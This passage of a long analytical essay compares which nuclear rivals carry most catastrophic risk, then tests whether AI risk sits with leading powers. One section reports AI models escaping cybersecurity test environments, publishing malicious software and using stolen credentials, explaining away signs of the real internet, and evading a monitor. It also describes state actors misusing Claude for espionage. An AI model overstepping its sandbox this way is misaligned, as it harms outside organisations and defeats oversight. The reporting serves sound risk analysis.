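Russia came first in both years, and its lead over North Korea was larger in 2025 than in the catastrophe survey, where the two rivalries got similar shares. The war in Ukraine probably explains the larger lead. A superpower losing a conventional war might fire a single battlefield nuclear weapon, as American agencies feared Russia would in 2022, so countries with large arsenals could also launch small nuclear attacks.

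Some evidence points the other way. The 2018 forecasters attributed very little of their estimate to Russia, but they were asked only about deaths inside Russia, so their answer would not cover a Russian attack on Ukraine. The latest Atlantic Council survey also ranks terrorist groups with the United States, although such groups are far from able to acquire an arsenal big enough to kill 10 million people. But Aylward and colleagues give no figures for India or Pakistan, the pair that matters most for this comparison. Their percentages also measure how many people expect an attack rather than how probable it is. If every respondent thought Russia had a 20 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon, none would say they expected it to.

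Most of the nuclear uses that experts imagine would probably stay small. Participants in Kwong and colleagues' workshops generally thought the most likely first explosion was a test or demonstration, perhaps over the sea. In about two-thirds of cases, their estimates implied that a nuclear war was more likely to stop after the adversary's first regional use than to escalate to American use, and least likely to reach an American state. Open Nuclear Network's *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2026) puts the risk of nuclear conflict between those two countries at 1.3 per cent through 2030, or some 0.26 per cent a year over about five years. That is around ten times the chance of a Chinese-American catastrophe in the 2024 survey. The methods differ, but a gap in that direction would be expected if most nuclear use stopped short of catastrophe.

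The Atlantic Council's survey results also vary widely from year to year. *Welcome to 2035* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2025) reported that 48 per cent of respondents expected nuclear use within ten years, up from 37 per cent the year before. A year later the figure was 22 per cent, even though India and Pakistan had since fired missiles at each other's air bases and the United States had bombed Iran. It is hard to believe that the danger over a whole decade fell by half in one year. More than 40 per cent of the latest respondents also expected another world war, so at least 18 per cent must expect the great powers to fight one without using nuclear weapons, which would be difficult.

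### Who answered, and why the groups differ

These surveys include few people from the countries most likely to fight. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* lists 447 respondents, of whom 231 are American citizens, four are Indian, two are Pakistani, one is Chinese and one is Iranian. None are from Russia or either Korea.

The 2024 survey represented South Asia better, with 15 per cent of its experts born in Pakistan. A quarter were born in the United States. But the survey was available only in English and included very few experts from eastern Europe, East Asia or the Middle East. Most worked in universities or think tanks rather than in governments or armed forces. Williams and colleagues wrote directly to 514 specialists, and 110 people took part, some of whom had heard of the survey in other ways. People who worry about nuclear war may have been more willing to spend a working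 day on the questions, which would raise the median.

One reason to prefer the superforecasters' 1 per cent is that they are used to being scored. Speakers at a seminar summarised in Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap* (2025) credited them with structured reasoning and careful calibration, meaning that events they call 10 per cent likely happen about 10 per cent of the time. The speakers added that superforecasters are usually rewarded for accuracy. A nuclear specialist may have more to lose professionally by dismissing a danger than by overstating it.

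But superforecasters mostly proved their skill on questions that were settled within six months. That practice may not help them forecast an event that has never happened, 20 years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, did score forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, but these concerned national borders and which countries had nuclear weapons. Both change slowly and for fairly well-understood reasons, unlike a crisis that escalates within hours. Skilled forecasters can also disagree greatly about nuclear attacks. In March 2022, eight with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon in London over the next month. Their answers spanned seven orders of magnitude, according to Kwong and colleagues.

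Another test asked participants to guess what the median expert would say. The third of experts who guessed best gave a median risk of 2 per cent, and the third who guessed worst gave 25 per cent. This seems to be only weak support for the lower estimates, because people tend to assume others think as they do, so anyone with an extreme view would guess badly. On a similar test about events before 2030, the experts who guessed best tended to give higher risks of catastrophe. Years of experience made no significant difference, and neither did the kind of expertise in Kwong and colleagues' workshops.

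Some of the forecasters' arguments for low estimates are weak. Several participants thought that killing 10 million people would take an extensive nuclear exchange against major cities. That is roughly true for Russia and NATO, but a few dozen small bombs could kill that many people in South Asia. These participants probably gave India and Pakistan too small a share of the total probability.

### Events since the 2024 survey

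By December 2026 there had been real events relevant to several of the survey's questions, though none was a clean test. Experts had given a 20 per cent chance of a war between India and Pakistan with more than 500 deaths in one year. The fighting of May 2025 appears to have killed fewer than 200 people. Gunmen killed 26 people in the attack near Pahalgam that set it off, fewer than the 30 deaths required by the question about terrorism. The median participant had said that an attack above that threshold would leave the risk of catastrophe unchanged. Yet this smaller attack led within weeks to ballistic missile fire and strikes on air bases, so participants probably underrated the danger of such attacks.

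Iran has no bomb. American and Israeli attacks have damaged its programme but perhaps strengthened its wish for one, so the experts' estimate of 25 per cent for 2030 could now be too high or too low. They were more clearly right to be pessimistic about arms control. The 25 experts who considered a successor to New START gave it a median chance of 20 per cent, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. These experts had thought that a new agreement would cut the risk of catastrophe by a fifth.

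The experts were more hopeful about a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. They thought it would cut the risk by a quarter and gave it a 15 per cent chance of being set up. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, the notice for a seminar on the survey, calls it the most promising of the policies, ahead of more familiar proposals such as ending the American president's sole authority to order a launch.

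None of these events helps much in choosing between the experts' 5 per cent and the superforecasters' 1 per cent. The experts' figure implied a 99.4 per cent chance of reaching late 2026 without a catastrophe, and the superforecasters' figure implied a 99.9 per cent chance. Even if there were no catastrophe by 2045, someone who began by thinking the two groups equally likely to be right would then favour the superforecasters by only 51 to 49.

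## Combining probability and severity: which rivals carry most of the risk

The gap between the experts' 5 per cent and the superforecasters' 1 per cent matters more for deciding how much to worry than for ranking the pairs of rivals. A lower total probability reduces every pair's expected harm by the same factor. The ranking depends on each pair's share of that total and on how many people a war between them would kill.

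### Expected deaths for each pair

The calculation below starts from the experts' rate of 0.24 per cent a year and the shares they gave each pair in the survey by Williams and colleagues. For each pair, it uses the median answer from experts who specialised in a different one: 20 per cent for Russia and NATO, 20 per cent for Korea, 15 per cent for India and Pakistan, and 10 per cent for China and the United States. That gives Russia and NATO a 0.049 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and India and Pakistan 0.037 per cent.

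Participants said which pair would be the main cause if nuclear weapons killed more than 10 million people, so India and Pakistan's 15 per cent share already allows for the chance that an exchange between them would stop after a few bombs. Reducing it again for that reason would count the same thing twice. The calculation still needs a death toll, because the shares don't show how far above 10 million the deaths would go. Williams and colleagues did not ask about larger catastrophes, and they warn that these probably account for much of the value of reducing nuclear risk.

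*Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) gives the highest tolls. Counting direct deaths and everyone left without food, it estimates 5.7 billion for a superpower war and 2.2 billion for the worst South Asian war that today's arsenals allow. Rodriguez's *How many people would be killed...* (2019) gives a much lower figure for a war between NATO and Russia. It estimates 51 million direct deaths, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 75 million, after allowing for doubt about whether each side would attack cities as well as military sites.

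| Assumption | Deaths, Russia and NATO | Deaths, India and Pakistan | Expected deaths a year, Russia and NATO | Expected deaths a year, India and Pakistan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full famine after either war | 5.7 billion | 2.2 billion | 2.8 million | 0.8 million | 3.5 |
| Famine only after a superpower war | 5.7 billion | 52–127 million | 2.8 million | 19,000–46,000 | 60–146 |
| No famine, cities attacked in both wars | 360 million | 52–127 million | 176,000 | 19,000–46,000 | 3.8–9.2 |
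| No famine, Rodriguez's toll for the superpowers | 51 million | 52–127 million | 25,000 | 19,000–46,000 | 0.5–1.3 |

The first ratio rises to 4.3 if we use the 25 per cent share that specialists on Russia and NATO gave that pair. Leaving out famine does not by itself narrow the gap. The gap closes only if the superpowers also aim mainly at each other's forces, while India and Pakistan hit cities so crowded that each bomb kills several hundred thousand people.

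The yearly figures are closer to upper limits than to forecasts, because they are calculated as if every catastrophe were a full-scale war. Smaller wars, such as one that killed 12 million people, would also count as catastrophes. The ratios are more reliable than the totals if death tolls for both pairs would fall short of their worst cases by about the same factor.

Xia's scenarios do not include a war confined to China and the United States or to Korea, so for these cases it is easier to ask how deadly a war would have to be to match the expected harm from other rivals. China and the United States account for half as much of the probability of nuclear war as Russia and NATO, so their war would have to be twice as deadly to match. That is unlikely while China's arsenal is so much smaller than Russia's. Matching the expected harm from India and Pakistan would require a war only one and a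 half times as deadly as theirs, which is possible if the United States attacked Chinese cities.

Korea has the same share as Russia and NATO. To match India and Pakistan on direct deaths, a Korean catastrophe would have to kill between 39 and 95 million people. If each of North Korea's 60 or so warheads killed 500,000 people, the average for the largest weapons in the South Asian scenarios, the total would be 30 million, plus those killed by American retaliation. So the death toll might reach the bottom of that range but probably not the top, since fewer than 80 million people live on the peninsula.

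### What would change the ranking

In the table, India and Pakistan have higher expected harm than Russia and NATO only in cases where relatively few people die, but overall expected harm is an average over all the cases. Suppose there is a 1 in 4 chance that either war would cause full famine, a 1 in 4 chance that only a superpower war would cause famine, and a 1 in 2 chance that the last row of the table is right. With these invented weights, Russia and NATO's expected harm is still about six times that of India and Pakistan. So even someone who thinks nuclear winter probably wouldn't happen should give it a lot of weight in this calculation.

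The table leaves out a combination of assumptions that poses a more serious challenge. If soot rises easily, India and Pakistan burn each other's cities, and the superpowers mostly spare each other's, the South Asian pair carries about 30 times as much expected harm as the superpowers. This is not far-fetched, since military planners may well prefer silos and bases to cities as targets. But it would reverse the overall ranking only if the superpowers spared cities in more than 70 per cent of their catastrophes and India and Pakistan never did.

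Shrinking only one of the wars can also tilt the result. A superpower war with 2,000 warheads, half of them on cities, might kill about 2 billion people, and its lead over a full South Asian war would nearly disappear. But the National Academies committee that proposed 2,000 warheads for a large war proposed 150 for a regional one. If 100 of those were Hiroshima-sized bombs on cities, about 280 million people would die, and the superpowers' lead would grow to more than nine to one.

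The shares are the other weak input, and the experts may have underestimated the share for India and Pakistan. Doubling it to 30 per cent would cut the first ratio in the table from 3.5 to 1.7. To reverse the ranking, India and Pakistan would need to cause about 2.6 times as many catastrophes as Russia and NATO, and none of the survey results support that.

### Rodriguez and Founders Pledge

Rodriguez (2019), in *Which nuclear wars should worry us most?*, reached a similar ranking by a cruder method. She scored each possible war from 1 to 3 on the size of the arsenals, the size of the populations and its probability, then added the scores. The United States and Russia came first, India and Pakistan second, and China against the United States, India or Russia third.

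Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so adding scores works only if each extra point represents a fixed multiple, such as ten times. A commenter on the Rethink Priorities post asked what that multiple was. The three-point scale also compresses large differences. The United States and Russia have 29 times as many warheads as India and Pakistan but can score at most two points more. Two of the three factors concern severity, which tilts the total towards higher risk scores for large countries with large arsenals.

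Rodriguez took her probabilities from a 2015 poll of 50 security experts, after correcting what she believed were several typos in its report. Another reader distrusted the poll because some of its reported results seemed exaggerated. Her ranking therefore supports the table above only modestly, although it rests on a different survey.

Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (2023), a guide for donors by Christian Ruhl, gives great-power war even more weight. Ruhl argues that the harm from nuclear war rises faster than the war's size. He reasons that if a terrorist bomb killed 100,000 people and an all-out war killed a billion, preventing the war would be worth 10,000 times as much as preventing the bombing, all else being equal.

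His main evidence for this steep rise is an estimate for a regional war. The Hiroshima bomb killed 70,000 to 140,000 people, and multiplying that by a hundred gives 7 to 14 million deaths. Xia and colleagues estimate that a hundred such bombs used in India and Pakistan would kill 27 million people directly and more than 250 million through famine.

Beyond that point the curve flattens. Going from 250 explosions of 100 kilotons in South Asia to 4,400 in a superpower war multiplies the weapons by almost 18 but the deaths by only 2.6. Ruhl accepts that the curve must level off once extra bombs would only "make the rubble bounce", but he places this at the far end of imaginable wars. In Xia's figures the flattening starts much earlier, partly because the size of the population limits the number of deaths. So Ruhl's argument is strong against spending heavily on nuclear terrorism but weaker against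 worrying about India and Pakistan, unless only the largest wars cause famine.

In *Framing the Questions*, Scouras warns about the opposite mistake. He thinks people discount the danger from Russia because North Korea and Iran seem more immediate, even though a war with either might be orders of magnitude less severe. That comparison of severity is fair for those two countries but not for India and Pakistan. Their worst war would kill more than a third as many people as the superpowers' worst war, by estimates of either direct deaths or famine deaths.

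### Collapse and extinction

If we measure risk by expected deaths, a billion deaths is ten times as bad as a hundred million. Some people think the collapse of civilisation or the extinction of humanity would be much worse than its death toll implies, because it would also destroy the prospects of future generations. They therefore care more about the rare worst cases than about the average.

Scouras says that humans would survive to repopulate the earth in every credible scenario. He recalls earlier fears that turned out to be wrong. In 1942 American physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Later generations feared that fallout would poison the whole planet, or that losing the ozone layer would kill anyone who went outdoors. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes, also describes nuclear war as unlikely to cause extinction directly.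 Even 5.7 billion deaths would leave well over a billion people alive.

Collapse is harder to dismiss. Ruhl relies on Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, who argues that survivors might be unable to rebuild because vital knowledge would be lost and easily reached fossil fuels would be gone. They might also rebuild under a lasting totalitarian government. Optimists reply that survivors would be scattered in many places, with stores and tools to help them start again. Humans also survived the eruption of the Toba volcano about 74,000 years ago, though they did not depend on farming then. No global industrial society has ever collapsed, so there is no precedent that could settle the disagreement.

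If a nuclear catastrophe could cause civilisation to collapse, arsenal size matters more for that risk than it does for average deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 10 catastrophes between Russia and NATO would cause collapse, compared with 1 in 100 between India and Pakistan. Russia and NATO would then carry 13 times as much of the risk of collapse as India and Pakistan, although their chance of a catastrophe is only a third higher. Large arsenals could also sustain a war for years, and new fires could replace the soot as it fell out of the stratosphere. Ruhl notes that hardly anyone has studied such a war.

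The comparison depends mainly on how much the two wars differ in their chance of causing collapse. If losing a quarter of humanity, roughly the toll of the worst South Asian war, would be enough to cause collapse, then both wars are a serious concern, but if it would take the failure of nearly all harvests, then the concern is almost entirely the superpowers.

China also belongs in this part of the comparison because the American arsenal alone is enough to burn a great many cities. China's own share of the danger will grow with its arsenal, which a 2022 American projection cited in the guide puts at about 1,500 warheads by 2035. In a review printed with the guide, Scouras calls deterrence among three comparable arsenals the hardest problem in nuclear strategy. Forces large enough to deter one rival may look too small to deter two acting together, so each side has a reason to build more.

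### The case against superpower dominance

The superpowers' lead comes from severity. On probability alone, the experts spread the danger fairly evenly. The non-specialists' median shares for the four pairs add up to 65 per cent, with 50 points from pairs that include a superpower and 35 from pairs that include a proliferator. Korea counts in both groups, so it is misleading to treat them as separate shares of one total. Including Israel and Iran would add to the proliferators' share, and also to the superpowers' if the United States joined in.

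Another reader of Rodriguez's post argued that the Middle East has many routes to nuclear war that are each unlikely but together might be more likely than any single route elsewhere. This is a reasonable concern, since a list of named rivals can miss such combined risk, but the reader offered no probabilities, and Israel is still the region's only nuclear-armed state.

A stronger objection is that regional wars could draw in larger powers. If only superpower wars cause famine, but one in 20 catastrophes between India and Pakistan grows into a superpower war, that would add about 104,000 expected deaths a year, more than twice the maximum directly caused by the South Asian war. India and Pakistan would still be far below the 2.8 million for Russia and NATO, and nearly all of the added deaths would come from superpower warheads.

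The likelihood of such a spread depends on alliances. The National Academies note that conflicts between countries with ties to the great nuclear powers are increasing, and name India and Pakistan, Iran and Israel, and China and Taiwan. But the United States has mostly tried to stop wars between India and Pakistan, and no treaty obliges it to fight in one. It has, however, promised to defend South Korea. Open Nuclear Network's forecasters put the chance of direct military conflict in Korea by 2030 at 9.2 per cent, and they saw alliance commitments as the way it could draw in the United States and China.

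The same forecasters thought that a Chinese takeover of Taiwan would raise the chance of a nuclear exchange between China and the United States from 1.3 to 2 per cent. They expected the largest increase, to 3.4 per cent, if the United States moved nuclear weapons into the region. By this estimate, a superpower's response to a regional crisis raises the risk more than the crisis itself does. But the model treats each crisis separately, so it doesn't account for a war in Korea starting while American forces are busy near Taiwan.

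As Scouras argues, a regional war could also make later wars more likely by weakening the habit of not using nuclear weapons. The record for other weapons is mixed. Limits on submarine warfare and on bombing cities broke down in the Second World War, and city bombing became routine. Syria's use of chemical weapons in the 2010s did not spread to other countries. But Scouras has also written that norms "cannot endure indefinitely without periodic violations", because people forget why they matter. The effect of a regional war on later ones would probably depend on whether the first side to use nuclear weapons gained anything by doing so.

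Preventive attacks also complicate the comparison. If the United States used a nuclear weapon to destroy a proliferator's programme, the deaths would count towards the risk from that pair of countries, not from superpowers or proliferators alone.

### Any use, catastrophe and collapse

The superpowers are not clearly the most likely countries to use at least one nuclear weapon. The South China Morning Post's *Over 2 billion would die in an India-Pakistan nuclear conflict* (2022) reports that Xia's team focused on India and Pakistan because it considered a nuclear war between them the most likely. These two countries also have the highest chance of a conventional war. The 2024 experts gave a 20 per cent chance of an Indian-Pakistani war before 2030, or nearly 4 per cent a year. *Nuclear weapons*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of a war between great powers at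 about 1 in 3 by 2050, or roughly 1.6 per cent a year.

If every conventional war were equally likely to turn nuclear, those figures would suggest that India and Pakistan are the most likely to use a nuclear weapon. That assumption is doubtful, because the experts' threshold of 500 deaths would include another conflict like the Kargil War, while a war between great powers would probably be much larger. Russia could also use a nuclear weapon against Ukraine, which has none, and geopolitical analysts named Russia more often than any other possible user. The evidence isn't enough to tell whether Russia or the India-Pakistan pair is more likely to use one.

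No pair of rivals dominates the probability of a nuclear catastrophe, but Russia and NATO probably account for the largest share of expected deaths. Their expected death toll is about three to four times that of India and Pakistan if both wars would cause severe famine, and the ratio is much higher if only a superpower war would. India and Pakistan are the pair most likely to rank second, and they could rank first if the superpowers would usually avoid striking cities.

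Most of the risk of civilisational collapse comes from the United States and Russia, and increasingly from China. This is the clearest of the three rankings because it depends on arsenal size, but the probability of collapse is the least certain number in the comparison.

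## The argument that AI risk, like nuclear risk, sits with the leading powers

The largest nuclear arsenals belong to two states, and frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time, comes from a few companies in a few countries. Researchers worry that such systems could cause mass death in three main ways. Great powers might go to war over them, terrorists or hostile governments might use them to attack computer networks or make dangerous viruses, and the systems might escape human control. If the superpowers carry most of the expected harm from nuclear war, the leading AI powers, the United States and China, may carry most of this risk too. The argument has four steps:

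1. The most capable systems can do the most harm.
2. Rivalry pushes the leaders to accept risks they would otherwise refuse.
3. Complex systems at the leading edge fail in ways that nobody foresaw.
4. So the leaders, rather than the countries behind them, carry most of the catastrophic risk.

Nuclear history offers some support for each of the first three steps. Only a superpower war could produce enough soot to leave most of humanity without food. Rivalry led both superpowers to keep missiles ready to launch on warning. The superpowers and their allies had 13 of the 15 false alarms listed by Baum and colleagues. But the conclusion compares the leaders with the countries behind them, and the first three steps could all be true even if those countries were more dangerous.

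### How researchers use nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz finds that many of them use the comparison in ways that don't depend on AI being much like nuclear weapons.

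Some writers on AI borrow nuclear concepts, such as deterrence, to describe competition between states. Others look to nuclear history for mistakes to avoid. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, but the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it. An AI treaty that fixed one country's lead in place might fail for the same reason. Soviet spies also penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first bomb, so a leading AI developer should not count on a long secret lead in which to make its systems safe. Still others use the history to make drastic proposals respectable, arguing that if governments once seriously discussed giving up national control of atomic energy, they can discuss international control of AI chips.

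The four-step argument relies more heavily on the comparison, because it applies a conclusion about where nuclear danger lies to AI. Hatz lists several differences that could undermine this. AI is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies build most of it, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. There has also been only one nuclear age, so nobody knows which of its features would recur. Nuclear history can therefore suggest the argument, but each step needs evidence about AI.

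### Do the most capable systems threaten the most harm?

Analysts can use an arsenal's warheads and their likely targets to estimate how much harm it could do. AI has no unit comparable to a warhead, so the case for the first step rests mainly on what future systems might do.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the claim that superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They think only rich states with AI companies, data centres and chip factories could be the first to build it. The United States and its allies are best placed to do so, and China may be able to compete.

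The advantage would be decisive only if military power grew in a sudden leap, since rivals could otherwise keep up, and if the new system undermined other countries' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If both conditions hold, the first step of the argument is clearly true. If AI improves more gradually, the leader's extra capacity for harm may be modest and short-lived. No existing model has caused a catastrophe, so there is no record for judging which possibility is more likely.

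### Would rivalry make the leaders take more risk?

Katzke and Futerman argue that a US race for superintelligence would be self-defeating even on its supporters' own beliefs. If the winner would dominate everyone else, a rival has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and in a race they would be under pressure to build it before they knew how to control it. Even a controllable system would give a few people enough power to end democracy at home.

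They do not estimate how likely any of this is, but some of the rivalry they describe already exists. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI with general human-level abilities. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Chinese and Russian leaders could reasonably read that as a threat. Still, Katzke and Futerman judged in 2024 that the idea of an all-out race had not yet had much influence on American policy.

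The nuclear record gives mixed support to their fear of war. Governments have attacked or considered attacking weaker rivals' nuclear programmes, in China, North Korea and Iran. Neither superpower attacked the other's programme, although some American officers wanted to attack the Soviet one. The United States and China can both retaliate with nuclear weapons, so a government would attack their data centres only if it feared the AI project more than the retaliation. Katzke and Futerman reply that a government might expect a limited attack, perhaps by hacking, to stay limited. This is possible, and similar confidence has worried observers of India and Pakistan. But nuclear weapons would cause many of the deaths in such a war, so counting those deaths as AI risk would partly double-count the risk already assigned to China and the United States as nuclear rivals.

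The second step also has a complication that affects who is to blame. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and in which safety work can even add to the risk by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner. If that is right, a country that is catching up can make the leader more reckless even if its own systems are harmless, so the danger comes from the two countries together, as it does with nuclear rivals.

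### A strategy aimed at both dangers

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rely heavily on nuclear strategy but see danger from other actors as well as the leading powers. They warn that AI could upset the balance of power and make a great-power war more likely, and they think rivalry makes governments more willing to gamble. They separately warn that the spread of AI systems that can hack or do expert work on viruses would make it easier for "rogue actors", including small pariah states and terrorists, to cause a catastrophe.

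Their proposals follow the same division. For the great powers, they suggest "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals' ability to sabotage a state's AI projects deters it from seeking dominance. To stop the spread to rogue actors, they would guard advanced chips, protect the trained parameters of powerful models from theft, and build technical barriers to misuse. They also want the United States to become more competitive in AI.

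The American planning against China in 1964 and the attack on Iran in June 2025 suggest that sabotage may be less dependable than this plan needs. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be too large to hide, so it might be easier to find than a nuclear plant. But an attack might still fail to stop the project, or the victim might escalate in response.

### When AI models broke into real systems

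The nearest AI counterpart to the nuclear close calls became public on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 servers belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and also broke into OpenAI's internal systems.

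Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. On 5 August Meta reported one case, which it blamed on a mistake by Irregular, an outside testing company (CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*). On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular also ran Google's test, and that the same security problems had led to the incidents at other companies.

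Ordinary mistakes were part of the cause. Anthropic's models had to break into a fictional target to find a hidden piece of information. They were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In Google's case the fictional company also shared its name with a real one, and either error might have been harmless alone.

Anthropic at first regarded its three cases as mainly operational failures. In September it added a fourth case in a fuller assessment and concluded that the models' behaviour was also at fault. The models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they took harmful actions to finish a narrow task. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them to enter a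 security company's database.

According to the assessment, each run involved a single copy of a model, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination with other copies and no goal beyond the assigned task. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. But its tests before release had not shown that the problem was this severe. One of its monitoring systems would probably have missed the worst incident, because the system took into account the model's written reasoning, which described the surroundings as simulated.

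This is good evidence for unforeseen failure, and some of it resembles what Perrow and Sagan described in nuclear forces. Small errors combined in unplanned ways, and a safeguard shared the weakness of the system it monitored. Sabin also cites a source who said the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures, which is the kind of organisational confusion Sagan would expect. But the events were not tightly coupled. Anthropic's runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, while a leader who received a missile warning might have had ten minutes.

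It is less clear that the models were dangerous because they were at the leading edge. Google's model guessed passwords and used login details it had found in public, which a less advanced model might also manage. In simulated repeats of its worst incident, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in roughly 80 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 but about 30 per cent with two newer models. This suggests that training matters as well as capability, although the improvement is uncertain because the newer models may have been responding to signs that the repeat was a simulation. The incidents show that leading developers can encounter a new kind of failure early, but followers could encounter it later with weaker safeguards.

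These break-ins are also weaker evidence of catastrophic risk than a false missile alarm. After a false alarm, the remaining steps to nuclear war are known, and forces stand ready to carry them out. Nobody has traced a similar path from the break-ins to mass death.

### Who reports failures

All four companies are American, but that is poor evidence that American AI is the most accident-prone, because a developer that never looks for incidents will have none to report. Lists of nuclear incidents are skewed in a similar way, with many American entries partly because American archives are open. Anthropic found its first three cases by searching about 141,000 records of tests, and missed the fourth because the search had left out some records. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

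Openness varies among American companies too. Irregular says it told the affected developers in late July, but Google confirmed its incidents only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them. At the start of September, Anthropic had disclosed three incidents and Google had disclosed none.

### What states behind the frontier have done

Recorded misuse by states less advanced in AI has so far consisted mostly of spying and propaganda. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Russia, a nuclear superpower but a follower in AI, appears repeatedly in the report. One group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage went after more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used Claude to automate much of the work, including rebuilding its malware whenever security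 products detected it. The group stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government body in North Africa.

A separate Russian operation used Claude to write pro-Russian stories for a radio station in the Central African Republic and to forge government documents. At least one of the nine influence operations in the report came from Iran. Most of the operations' content reached few real people, although state broadcasters gave some of it a wider audience.

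These harms are serious for the victims but far below a catastrophe. Less advanced states have not done anything with AI comparable to what people fear from the most powerful future systems, which fits the argument, but neither have the leading powers. Smith (2025) reported on what Anthropic called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI, which the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. By September 2026, Anthropic had found every class of attacker it investigated working the same way, including lone individuals.

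Apart from one case of illicit copying, the misuse also did not involve Anthropic's most powerful models. Safeguards may have stopped attackers from using those models, or older models may have been good enough. If older models are also good enough for the worst kinds of misuse, the first step of the argument is much weaker. The evidence cannot settle this, because Anthropic sees only how people use Claude. A government that used its own model, or one it had downloaded, would not appear in the report.

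### How far the argument gets

The second step seems the best supported, at least if governments come to believe that superintelligence would determine who dominates the world. The first is plausible for future systems but unproven for current ones. There is evidence for the third, but mostly for failures that followers could repeat.

The four-step argument is not enough to establish the conclusion, because it includes no probabilities or death tolls for AI catastrophes. Without them, it cannot be used to rank leaders and followers by expected harm, which is roughly possible for nuclear rivals.

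The argument is stronger on whose actions create the danger. The Russian spies in Anthropic's report used an American company's product, much as Khan built his business on European centrifuge designs. Leading developers decide how fast to advance, what to test and who can use their models, so they can reduce the risk of harm by others. Anthropic supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI, which suggests it does not expect one company's restraint to be enough. But how long the leaders keep that influence depends on how quickly others can copy their models or download equivalents.

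## Where the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI breaks down

The leading AI developers can limit who uses their best models only until somebody else offers an equivalent. The first nuclear powers kept their lead for years or decades, whereas AI developers keep theirs for months. Other differences between the technologies also affect how much of the risk comes from the leaders, and some increase their share.

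### How fast each technology spreads

The Soviet Union first tested a nuclear bomb four years after the first American test, China 19 years after, Pakistan 53 and North Korea 61. The closest AI equivalent to these gaps is the time an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run, takes to match the best model that a company keeps on its own computers.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap on a common scale of test scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was at the level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

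The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where the link to harm is more direct. Lee and Barry (2026), writing for the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months after comparing the leading closed models with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*). The British government's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

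The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. But even ten months is only about a fifth of the time the Soviet Union needed.

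These lags also differ slightly from the nuclear dates, because they measure how far open-weight models trail a leader that keeps improving. North Korea's date marks when it matched the American bomb of 1945, though it has never come near matching the American arsenal. The risk of misuse depends less on how far a model trails the leader than on whether it is already dangerous.

AI also spreads to more people at once. The Soviet test of 1949 gave no other country a bomb, but when a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, every government, company and criminal group with suitable computers can have the model that day. Within a few months at most, others can misuse a new capability as well as the leaders, so the speed of spread moves risk away from the leaders.

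### Copying a model and making a bomb

A government that obtains a bomb design still has to make plutonium or enriched uranium. Libya had blueprints from the Khan network but never made either material. A copied AI model is ready to use, whether someone downloaded it legally or stole it.

Klyman and Piliero point out in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that intelligence agencies can fairly easily notice reactors, centrifuges and scientists crossing a border. Little can stop an openly released model from spreading, and anyone who has it can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further on dangerous data. AISI stresses that release is irreversible. The developer can no longer monitor or ban users, or withdraw the model.

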